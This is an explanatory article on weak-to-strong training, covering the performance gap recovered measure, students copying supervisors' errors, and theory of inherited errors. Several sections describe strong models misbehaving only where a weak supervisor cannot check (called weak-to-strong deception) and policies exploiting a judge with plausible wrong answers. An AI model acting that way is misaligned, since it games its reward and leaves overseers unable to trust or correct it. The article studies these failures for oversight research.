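# How strong models copy or exploit weak supervisors in weak-to-strong training

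## What is weak-to-strong training, and how can it go wrong?

Weak-to-strong training means training a machine-learning model on labels from a less capable model. Researchers use it mainly to simulate a situation they cannot yet set up directly, in which people supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer fully check. The less capable model represents the people, and the more capable one represents the future system.

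Developers today steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common and poorly rated behaviour rarer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that introduced weak-to-strong training, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A rater would struggle to tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The rating would still carry some information, but part of it would be wrong, and the rater would not know which part.

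One response, called scalable oversight, is to strengthen the rater, for instance with a second model that points out flaws. The other is to leave the rater weak and try to make the strong model generalize correctly from imperfect labels. The essay *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* treats the two as orthogonal approaches to the same problem.

The second approach is hard to study because a task that people cannot evaluate has no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the training worked. Burns and colleagues instead chose tasks with known answers, withheld those answers from the strong model, and trained it on labels from a small model that stood in for human supervisors.

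### The procedure, and one number to sum it up

The procedure has three steps.

1. **Make the weak supervisor.** Researchers take a small pretrained model, one that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, and fine-tune it (train it further) on correct labels for the task. It then labels examples that it has not seen. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, so that the supervisor trained on one half and labelled the other. Its labels there were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of "yes". In chess they were simply the move it rated likeliest.
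2. **Train the strong student.** A larger pretrained model trains on these weak labels. It sees no correct label during this step.
3. **Train a ceiling model.** A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, the level the student might have reached under a perfect supervisor.

All three models then take the same test, which the researchers mark against the correct answers. Burns and colleagues combine the three scores into the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

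PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student scores 15 points above the supervisor and the ceiling model scores 30 points above it, so PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means weak labels worked as well as correct ones. PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

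*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) adopts the measure for a mathematical analysis of the same problem. But because PGR is a ratio, it can make a small gain look large. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 62%, PGR is also 0.5, though the student has gained only one point. PGR also depends on the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe intuitively as "everything the strong model knows". That description is reasonable, though fine-tuning on a limited set of correct labels may not bring out everything the model knows.

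### Why a student can beat its teacher

PGR above zero is surprising, because the student is trained to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, naive fitting should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of exactly zero. So the student can surpass its supervisor only by falling short of its training objective. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same set-up, concludes that the student must not become too good at predicting its supervisor's labels.

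The usual explanation is pretraining. A model that can write complicated code has probably already learned a good deal about whether code does what someone asked for. The labels only need to indicate which of many possible tasks the trainers want it to do with the code. Similarly, a professional translator who receives a phrasebook full of mistakes from a tourist can tell that the tourist wants Portuguese, and will write better Portuguese than the phrasebook's. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a companion essay to the OpenAI paper, describes the goal as eliciting the strong model's capabilities as if correct labels had been available. Its example is a model that learns the concept "truth" from questions people can answer and applies it to questions they cannot.

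*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a student can surpass its supervisor when pretraining has already placed the student close enough to a good solution. In this analysis, the student improves and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's bias.

Other theorists emphasize different causes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by what they assume: a student with more capacity than its teacher, a student under heavier regularization (a penalty that discourages close fitting), or training that stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. If prior knowledge explains the student's success, a more capable student should do better, but if early stopping explains it, that same student might perform very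 well at first and then get worse with more training.

Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. What happens in the part of the gap that the student does not recover?

### Two failures that can share a score

The first possibility is **error copying**, where the student reproduces the supervisor's mistakes even though it could have answered correctly. Suppose a bookkeeper joins a small firm whose owner has always entered delivery charges under the wrong heading. She learned the right heading at college, but she uses the wrong one because it appears in every ledger the owner gives her. If she had never learned the right heading, her mistake would be ignorance, not error copying. In an experiment, the ceiling model helps to separate the two cases because it shows which questions a model of that size can get right.

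Burns and colleagues connect error copying to an older worry in theoretical work, the "human simulator". A very capable model trained on human labels might learn to predict what a person would say and give that as its answer, even when it could give a better one.

The second possibility is **selective misbehaviour**, in which the student behaves well where the supervisor can judge and badly where it cannot. The student is then like a contractor who renovates a house for an owner who knows nothing about building. He paints smoothly and hangs the doors properly, but leaves out half the insulation behind the plasterboard. The owner pays him because she finds nothing wrong with the parts she knows how to check.

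Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) study this in *Super(ficial)-alignment* and call it weak-to-strong deception. They sort cases by whether the strong model knows the answer and whether the weak one does. Weak-to-strong training is meant for the cases where only the strong model knows the answer, because there it can improve on its supervisor. But in those cases the supervisor also cannot notice if something goes wrong. As an example, they imagine a strong model that learns during training that its supervisor does not recognize amphetamine as a drug, and then misbehaves on methamphetamine, which the supervisor does not recognize either.

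The word "deception" suggests a plan, but the definition does not require one. The contractor may have left out the insulation because he meant to cheat, or because he ran short of time and cut corners wherever nobody had ever complained. The term "selective misbehaviour" describes only the pattern. Yang and colleagues' experiment gives the student a second, conflicting goal, but whether it shows anything more than a pattern is a separate question.

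PGR cannot tell these failures apart. Take 100 multiple-choice questions and the scores from before. The supervisor gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and to keep things simple let those 40 be its entire blind spot (in general the blind spot also includes cases on which the supervisor is unsure). The ceiling model gets 90 right, and its ten misses all lie among the 40. Here are three invented students:

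| Student | Right among the supervisor's 60 correct | Right among the supervisor's 40 wrong | Total | PGR | Its 25 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors | 45 | 30 | 75 | 0.5 | On both sides |
| Error copying | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.5 | The same wrong answers as the supervisor's |
| Selective misbehaviour | 60 | 15 | 75 | 0.5 | Different wrong answers, all in the blind spot |

An average doesn't show where the errors fall, which affects how many the supervisor can catch. A supervisor that checks the first student's work can catch 15 of its 25 errors. It catches none of the other two students' errors and would rate both as flawless. At least 15 of the copying student's 25 errors are on questions that the ceiling model answers correctly, so these count as copying in the strict sense.

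If the questions only allow "yes" or "no", the last two rows become identical, because a question that the supervisor gets wrong has only one possible wrong answer. Many of the tasks in this literature have this format. For them, counting errors is not enough, even if one knows which questions they occur on. One also needs a comparison, such as a second student trained on the same weak labels without the conflicting goal.

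### Fixed labels or a judge

In the setup described so far, the supervisor writes its labels once, before the student's training begins, so nothing the student does can change them. The supervisor mislabels particular examples, and the student may or may not learn the pattern behind those mistakes.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the strong model, usually called the policy, writes its own answer to a question. A judge, which may be a weaker model, reads the answer and approves or rejects it. Training makes approved kinds of answer more likely, the policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats for hundreds of steps or more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a typical version. Its judge never changes during training and sees the question and the policy's visible solution but no answer key. The judge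 votes eight times on each solution, and the reward is the share of votes in favour.

The policy only has to write an answer that the judge accepts, which need not match the judge's own answer. This allows judge exploitation, in which the policy raises the judge's approval by producing wrong answers that the judge scores as correct. Wang (2026) writes in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that a judge without an answer key scores plausibility rather than correctness.

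Suppose, as a made-up example, that a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). A correct answer is then more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. But suppose the judge also accepts 95% of wrong answers of one particular kind, say those with tidy working and a slip in the last line. At the start of training the policy hardly ever writes such answers, so they barely affect the judge's average. Once the policy produces a few, training favours them over correct answers, because the judge accepts them 95% of the time and correct answers only 80% of the time. They become common, and the false-positive rate climbs even though the judge has not changed. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare judging mistake common, whereas a rare mistake in fixed labels stays rare.

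Developers often combine the two kinds of training. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use it to score a policy's answers during reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels but did not run the reinforcement learning step, and they list whether such a model would hold up under it as an open question. If the reward model copies its supervisor's errors, the policy could learn to exploit them.

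### How large is the gap?

Everyone agrees that the student should be more capable than the supervisor. There is less agreement on how to say by how much.

The easiest measure of a model's strength is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, but this measure is rough because newer models often perform better with fewer parameters. Wang pairs a policy with a judge that has 0.39 times as many parameters, but the two solve the same school mathematics problems about equally well (61% for the policy, 58.5% for the judge).

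Burns and colleagues measure model strength by pretraining compute, the amount of calculation that went into making each model. Their models span a factor of ten million in compute. This measure reflects both model size and the amount of training data. It works well within a family of models that share a design, but is less informative for comparing models from different families.

Task accuracy can be a misleading measure of the gap in ability between the policy and its judge, because it can change during the experiment. In Kenton and colleagues' set-up, the policy is the larger model and has more potential, but it starts out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems and overtakes it after a little training. Measured by accuracy, the gap therefore has the wrong sign at the first step. Solving a problem is also a different skill from marking someone else's solution, so Wang compares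 how well the policy solves problems with how well the judge separates right solutions from wrong ones. This is closer to what matters in training, though it puts two different abilities on one scale.

Finally, Elo ratings, which come from chess, are calculated from wins and losses. A player who is 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), experiments in which models debate before a judge have used the debaters' Elo to measure capability, or "persuasiveness". In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) separate a model's general Elo from its Elo at a particular oversight game. In their account, the game-specific Elo is flat while a model is too weak to play at all, rises with general Elo, then flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. For example, two superhuman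 players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however much their general Elo differs.

So "the gap widened" can mean several things, and an experiment may show a trend on one scale and nothing on another. A researcher can widen the gap by enlarging the student or by shrinking the supervisor. Shrinking the supervisor usually makes its labels or judgements worse as well, and any extra failures may come from the worse supervision alone. For reinforcement learning, Wang calls these two explanations the "gap account", in which the distance between judge and policy determines how fast exploitation proceeds, and the "judge account", in which the judge's own quality determines it.

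The central question is whether either failure grows as the capability gap between student and supervisor widens. Error copying could go either way, because a larger student has more capacity to learn its supervisor's mistakes but also more knowledge that contradicts them. For selective misbehaviour, a wider gap means more cases that the student can answer correctly and its supervisor cannot, so the total would increase even if the student misbehaved in a constant share of those cases. Only experiments can show whether that share also rises.

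## Do strong students copy their supervisor's mistakes, and more so as the gap widens?

Strong students copy some of their supervisor's mistakes, but it is less clear whether they copy more as the gap widens. The largest experiment on the question, by Burns and colleagues in 2023, seems to give mixed evidence. Larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, but at large gaps the students got worse as training went on.

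Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning pretrained models that OpenAI had not yet turned into assistants. They paired smaller supervisor models with larger student models on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions and balanced so that guessing would score 50%. In the chess puzzles, the model had to name the best first move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and then labelled another 50,000 for the student. In reward modelling, the model had to predict which of two replies to a ChatGPT user a human rater had preferred.

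### The effect of the gap depends on the task

The table gives the results as percentages, so a PGR of 50% is the same as 0.5.

| Task | PGR | With a larger student | With a larger supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even at very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
| Chess | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% at small gaps | Falls | Rises steeply |
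| Reward modelling | About 10% | Changes little | Almost never exceeds 20% |

On the language tasks, PGR rose with a larger student and fell with a smaller supervisor, although both changes widened the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR was about 25%. These results don't support a general rule that a wider gap lowers PGR, though they suggest that a worse supervisor does.

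In chess, by contrast, larger students with the same supervisor recovered a smaller part of the gap, and their accuracy levelled off or perhaps even declined. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they could already solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some students worse than a model of the same size that had not been fine-tuned.

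PGR can fall even if the student copies no more of its supervisor's mistakes, so measuring copying requires comparing their answers directly. A chess position allows many bad moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and play a different bad one. PGR can also fall because the ceiling rises faster than the student's score. If the supervisor solves 30% of puzzles, the student 40% and the ceiling model 50%, PGR is 50%. If a larger model has a ceiling of 60% but still scores 40% as a student, PGR drops to 33%.

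### Measuring how much the student copies

The simplest measure of copying is agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Burns and colleagues found that, for every task and model size, agreement was high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the student repeats some errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. The student agrees with it on 92% of those, and on 52% of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. Then:

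- Agreement is 0.70 × 92% + 0.30 × 52% = 64.4% + 15.6% = 80%.
- Student accuracy is 0.70 × 92% + 0.30 × 48% = 64.4% + 14.4% = 78.8%.

The student and supervisor agree on 80% of the questions, but the supervisor is right on only 70%. At least 10% of the questions must therefore be shared mistakes, and here the true figure is 15.6%. Despite copying these mistakes, the student beats its supervisor by 8.8 points, because it corrects the supervisor's errors on 14.4% of the questions and adds its own on only 5.6%.

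Burns and colleagues then compared students of different sizes and found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less overall on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. On the language tasks, the decline was especially strong for questions the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the researchers, since they had trained every student to match the supervisor and a larger model has more capacity to do so. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Earlier work on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, had found something similar.

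This is good news about copying, but less good than it looks. A larger student knows more answers, so one would expect it to share fewer of its supervisor's errors even if it copied just as readily. Strictly, only errors that the student could have avoided count as copying. Take 100 questions that the supervisor gets wrong, with invented scores:

- A small ceiling model answers 30 of them correctly, and the small student answers 20. The student agrees with 80 of the supervisor's errors, but could have avoided only about 10 of them.
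- A large ceiling model answers 90 correctly, and the large student answers 48. This student agrees with only 52 of the errors, but could have avoided about 42.

Agreement with errors has fallen from 80% to 52%, while strict copying has roughly quadrupled.

PGR helps show which of these is happening. If neither the student nor the ceiling model misses anything the supervisor gets right, PGR is the share of correctable errors the student corrects. In the example, it falls from 20/30, or 67%, to 48/90, or 53%. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, PGR rose with student size while agreement with errors fell, so larger students probably made better use of what they knew. In reward modelling, PGR stayed near 10%, which under the same simplifying assumption means that students of every size left about nine in ten correctable errors uncorrected. If PGR stays flat as the ceiling rises, the student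 leaves more correctable errors uncorrected, because there are more to correct.

### Larger students can still get worse during training

Burns and colleagues also tested students repeatedly during training. When the gap in compute was small, accuracy measured against the correct answers typically rose throughout. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch (one full pass through the training data).

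If a student's performance declines within the first epoch, the student must be learning general patterns in how its supervisor labels examples, including patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. Models usually overfit by memorizing examples they see many times, but in the first epoch every example is new.

To measure how much this hurts performance, the researchers used the correct labels to choose when to stop training. They call this "cheating", since nobody supervising a superhuman model would have those labels. Stopping at that point raised PGR on reward modelling by about 5 percentage points, from a starting figure of only about 10%. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than when training stopped at the student's best match with the weak labels. These gains may be slightly too high, because picking the best of several noisy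 test scores favours lucky ones.

How can larger students copy less while also suffering more from overfitting? The agreement finding compares different students with one another, whereas the overfitting finding follows one student over time. Here is the earlier example again, now as the end point of a large student's training, next to an invented small student with the same supervisor:

| Student | Agrees when supervisor is right | Agrees when supervisor is wrong | Total agreement | Accuracy |
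|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, end of training | 94% | 80% | 89.8% | 71.8% |
| Large, at its best | 93% | 35% | 75.6% | 84.6% |
| Large, end of training | 92% | 52% | 80% | 78.8% |

The large student loses almost six points of accuracy after its peak because it learns more of the supervisor's errors. It still ends up with far fewer of those errors than the small student. The small student has a much smaller gain to lose, because its accuracy never rises far above the supervisor's.

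This also means that a finding that larger students copy less applies only to the amount of training tested. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that larger students surpassed a smaller teacher only while training data was limited. With enough data, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's.

### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

If overfitting depends on learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes, how much a student overfits should depend on how easy that pattern is to learn. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial supervisors.

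They first trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student barely improved on the supervisor, and the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right.

Next, the researchers made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Because nothing in a question predicted whether its label was wrong, the student could not learn the errors, and it became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the labels of the easily imitated supervisor, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

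The same thing happened when they fine-tuned full models on the language tasks. They took correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak model would get wrong, choosing which ones to flip. PGR varied widely between these label sets, although all were equally accurate. When the wrong labels were on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

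The most extreme version made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question, as "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", and then asking the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 20% on the original tasks to 0.2%, so nearly all the benefit of a stronger student was lost even though the capability gap had not changed.

The fall in student-supervisor agreement as students get larger is less reassuring than it may seem, because the students in these experiments had not learned in pretraining how a small language model makes mistakes. A future model trained on human writing may know very well how people make mistakes, so Burns and colleagues warn that their set-up may understate the "human simulator" problem.

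### What it takes for a student to improve

The artificial errors also raise the question of whether students gain more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examined this on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiment. It used 12 pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The supervisors had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion.

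Their data also comes closest to a direct count of strict error copying. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were each right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. Because these are yes-or-no questions, it must have given the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1% of the time.

Some of the 28.1% is probably instability rather than copying, because Goel and colleagues found that training a model on a different random half of the correct labels flips about 10% of its predictions. On the other hand, they trained their students with the confidence loss, which encourages a student to trust its own predictions over the weak labels, so ordinary fine-tuning might have led to more copying.

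The student did worse on questions it had trained on than on new ones. Among training questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student was correct 56% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake the other 44%. On new questions of the same kind, it made the supervisor's mistake 28% of the time. So part of what the student learns from wrong labels is specific to the training examples, and part carries over to new questions.

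Agreeing with the supervisor is sometimes useful, too. On test questions where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. It had evidently learned things from the supervisor that a model of its size did not learn from correct labels on a different half of the data. On average the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%, a PGR of roughly 46%. A student that got every question right that either the supervisor or the ceiling model did would have scored 89.2%, so the ceiling model is not a true upper limit.

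To measure how alike two models are, Goel and colleagues correct for chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The basic formula is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. In the worked example above, the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student on 78.8%, so unrelated models would agree on 0.70 × 78.8% + 0.30 × 21.2% = 61.5% of questions. The supervisor and student actually agree on 80%, so their similarity is (80 − 61.5)/(100 − 61.5), or about 0.48. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

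Goel and colleagues measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before training on the weak labels, and compared this with the accuracy the student gained from training. The correlation was −0.85, so students that differed more from their supervisor tended to gain more. But a student that starts well behind its supervisor has more room to improve and also tends to differ from it more. When the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation weakened to −0.35.

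It is also better evidence about the effect of the task than about the effect of the gap, because similarity depended mostly on the task and hardly on which two models were paired. The models were also close in size. Across the 12 pairs, the student corrected 68% to 77% of the correctable errors, with no clear relation to parameter count.

The researchers also tried weaker supervisors, including one with only half a billion parameters, but dropped them because some students became less accurate than they were before training. This made sense for a study of what drives gains, but it removed some of the widest gaps between supervisor and student, and the cases where weak labels did the most damage.

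Goel and colleagues then asked whether models' errors grow more alike as models become more capable. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two hard multiple-choice benchmarks, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers use similar data for instruction tuning. The trend appeared with most of the similarity measures they tried, but one based on the distance between the models' predicted probabilities stayed flat.

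This result comes from comparing models of similar ability, so it does not show that a strong student shares more errors with a much weaker supervisor. It does suggest a future problem if supervisors and students improve together. If both make the same mistakes, the student will be less likely to disagree with a wrong label and will have less to learn from the supervisor.

### What newer experiments have confirmed

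The finding that strong students can outperform their weak supervisors has replicated well. In 2024 EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters, and found that the student consistently outperformed its supervisor across 21 language datasets. But this experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't show what happens when the gap between student and supervisor changes.

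Several later experiments did vary it, and their clearest shared result is that better supervisors produce better students. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) found this with two older families of small models, Pythia and GPT-2. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that, when trained on preferences, a student with 7 billion parameters improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. That paper attributes the improvement to the smaller gap, but since the student's size stayed the same, the better supervisor could equally explain it.

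*The Capabilities and Limitations* also found that the largest GPT-2 model overfitted to labels from the smallest, and that further training pulled students' accuracy down towards their supervisor's. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak models into one supervisor, found a PGR above 100% for two neighbouring GPT-2 sizes. But in a harder version of the task, where supervisors learned from easy questions and students faced difficult ones, making the smallest supervisors more accurate did not help the largest students.

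The evidence is weaker for the most encouraging trend of 2023, that PGR on language tasks rises with student size. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports larger gains when a 3B-parameter model supervises a 7B model than when a 1.5B model supervises a 3B model. But the supervisor and the student both changed between those two cases, and the paper measures raw improvement rather than PGR and tests its own method instead of plain fine-tuning.

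Results on mathematics show how little PGR can have to do with the size of the gap. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives PGRs for two model families on two sets of problems, before applying its own remedy. From the accuracies it reports before and after that remedy, one can work out roughly how far apart the supervisor and the ceiling model were:

| Models and problems | Gap in accuracy between supervisor and ceiling | PGR |
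|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, school mathematics (GSM8K) | about 6 points | 7% |
| DeepSeek, competition mathematics (MATH) | about 8 points | 66% |
| Llama 3, competition mathematics (MATH) | about 20 points | 36% |
| DeepSeek, school mathematics (GSM8K) | about 27 points | 51% |

The smallest gap has the lowest PGR, and the PGRs for the other three gaps follow no simple order. Differences between tasks and model families seem to matter more here than the gap. The 7% is also less dramatic than it looks, because the 70-billion-parameter student had only about six points to gain over its 8-billion-parameter supervisor. It gained less than half a point.

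Parameter counts are no better a guide. *EnsemW2S* found drastically different ceilings for GPT-2-XL and Qwen-1.8B, although the two models are similar in size.

Results on human preferences also remain poor. In 2026 Anthropic tried five carefully tuned methods on chat preferences, mathematics and coding, and most reached a PGR of only about 20%. In a related Anthropic project, two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods for one pair of models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one, and recovered 23% of the gap. Plain fine-tuning would presumably have done no better than these tuned methods.

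The clearest sign that larger students can suffer more comes from *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which varied the sizes of both models while the student learned from a teacher during pretraining. On text like the training data, weaker teachers became less helpful as students grew, and an 8-billion-parameter student did worse with every smaller teacher tested. But smaller teachers improved its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text and its performance on other tasks. Pretraining on a teacher's predictions uses far more data than fine-tuning on labels, so these results cannot show what happens in Burns and colleagues' set-up.

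Their most direct finding on copying is that larger students agree less with the supervisor's errors, but the evidence still comes mainly from their own models. Goel and colleagues recorded which errors each student repeated, but couldn't test the effect of size because their students were all nearly the same size. A proper test would use the same supervisor for students of widely varying sizes and count only the repeated errors that a ceiling model of the student's size avoids.

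## What decides which errors a student inherits?

A student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can express, if it has enough labels and training time to learn them. The theory starts from a case in which the student inherits all of the supervisor's errors.

Suppose a supervisor values houses by adding 3 for each room and 2 for each unit of garden, when the correct figure for gardens is 1. The student uses a rule of the same form but must work out both numbers from the supervisor's labels. A house with one room and one unit of garden is labeled 5, and a house with two rooms and the same garden is labeled 8, so a room must add 3 and a unit of garden must add 2. After two labels the student has learned the supervisor's rule, including the mistake about gardens, and more labels of the same kind won't correct it.

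*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves the same for linear rules of any size. If a rule has 1,000 adjustable numbers and the inputs are random, 1,000 labels determine all of them, and a student trained on at least that many is an exact copy of its supervisor, with a PGR of zero. The paper also shows that a student with more features than its supervisor still becomes an exact copy once its features and its labels both outnumber the dimensions of the data. A student that improves on its supervisor must therefore be unable to express some of the supervisor's errors, or run out of labels or training time before it learns them.

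### Errors the student cannot express

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student gains when it cannot express some of the errors. Their result is an inequality:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Error here means the average squared difference from the correct answers. The misfit is the average squared difference that remains between student and supervisor after the student has been trained to match the supervisor as closely as possible. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, so if the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.16, the student's error is at most 0.09.

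That is a strong claim, and it needs strong assumptions:

- The task is to predict a number, and training minimizes squared error.
- The student's features stay fixed. Training picks a function of those features from a convex set, which means that a blend of any two functions in the set also belongs to it. Training only the last linear layer of a network meets this condition.
- The correct function belongs to the set.
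- The student finds the closest possible match to its supervisor over all inputs, and not just over a sample.

The supervisor itself can be anything at all.

The proof treats the truth, the supervisor and the student as three points, where squared distance is average squared difference. The functions available to the student form a region that contains the truth, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest the supervisor. The angle at the student's corner of the triangle must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step towards the truth would keep the student inside the region and bring it closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because it is already at the nearest point. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

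For a student that trains only a linear layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equation. The student then inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can express and filters out the rest.

Suppose a supervisor that estimates house prices has two unrelated faults. It exaggerates the effect of gardens, which adds 0.09 to its average squared error. It also values houses too high when the photographs show sunshine and too low when they show rain, which adds another 0.16, for a total of 0.25. A student with a feature for garden size but none for the weather learns the garden fault but cannot learn the weather fault. Its error is therefore 0.09, and the improvement of 0.16 over its supervisor equals the misfit. A student with features for both gardens and weather can match every one of the supervisor's valuations, so it inherits the full error of 0.25.

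### What this means for a wider gap

In this picture, adding features to a student while keeping the supervisor the same can only increase the error it inherits. But extra features may also let the student express more of the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact sum for a linear student:

student's error = part of the truth it cannot express + part of the supervisor's error it can express

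Here are three invented students of the same house-price supervisor. Location affects the true price, and the supervisor handles it correctly.

| Student's features | Truth it cannot express | Error it inherits | Total error | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Garden, location | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Garden, location, weather | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

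The student's gain over its supervisor rises and then disappears as the student gets richer features. The performance gap recovered (PGR), calculated from error rates, is 64% for the middle student and zero for the last one, although both would make no errors if trained on correct labels. Under this theory, a wider gap between student and supervisor can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the student's extra features capture the task or the supervisor's mistakes.

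However, real pretraining doesn't simply add features to a smaller model's list. A larger model may have different features, which make the truth easy to express and the supervisor's mistakes hard to express. That would fit Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students agree less with their supervisor's errors.

Charikar and colleagues show that a larger model does not always have more useful features. In simulations, they gave an 8-layer network and a 2-layer network so little pretraining data that the smaller one learned better features. When the smaller network then supervised the larger one, the student did worse than its supervisor by roughly the amount they disagreed (the misfit), because the student's features could not represent the truth well. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features and not to its size alone.

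With better-pretrained students, gain and misfit matched almost exactly in simulations and closely in tests on predicting the properties of molecules. But on one of the molecular datasets, the inequality did not quite hold as stated. It limited the best student's error to 0.90, but the error was 1.07, and the students of all seven other supervisors also exceeded their limits, by smaller amounts. A second version of the theorem allows for this with extra terms, which evidently mattered on this dataset. These terms shrink as the student gets more labels and as its features get closer to expressing the truth.

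### Why a supervisor's accuracy is not enough

Two equally accurate supervisors can produce different students if a student filters out some errors and keeps others. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the largest part of the supervisor's error lies outside what the student can express, since the student filters out errors it can't express. For example, suppose the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1, and the student's inability to express part of the truth adds 2 to its own error. If the student filters out the 4, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it filters out the 1, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

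This helps explain why Goel and colleagues found that differences between supervisor and student other than accuracy also matter. It also complicates experiments that replace a supervisor with a weaker one, because the weaker one may make different kinds of mistakes as well as more of them.

Without any correct labels, one often cannot tell which errors the student has filtered out. Li and Cai construct two situations that look identical until someone checks the answers. In a simplified version, the supervisor adds 1 to its answer when a coin lands heads and subtracts 1 when it lands tails. The student cannot see the coin, so it leaves out this adjustment, and its misfit is 1.

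- If the correct answer also goes up by 1 on heads and down by 1 on tails, the supervisor had this part right. Leaving it out adds 1 to the student's error.
- If the correct answer goes down on heads and up on tails, the supervisor was off by 2 each time, which costs 4 in squared error. The student is off by only 1, so it gains 3.

The student's predictions and the supervisor's predictions are the same in both situations, so their disagreement is too. The misfit inequality rules out the bad situation if we assume that the student can express the truth. Someone supervising a model on questions nobody can answer cannot check that assumption.

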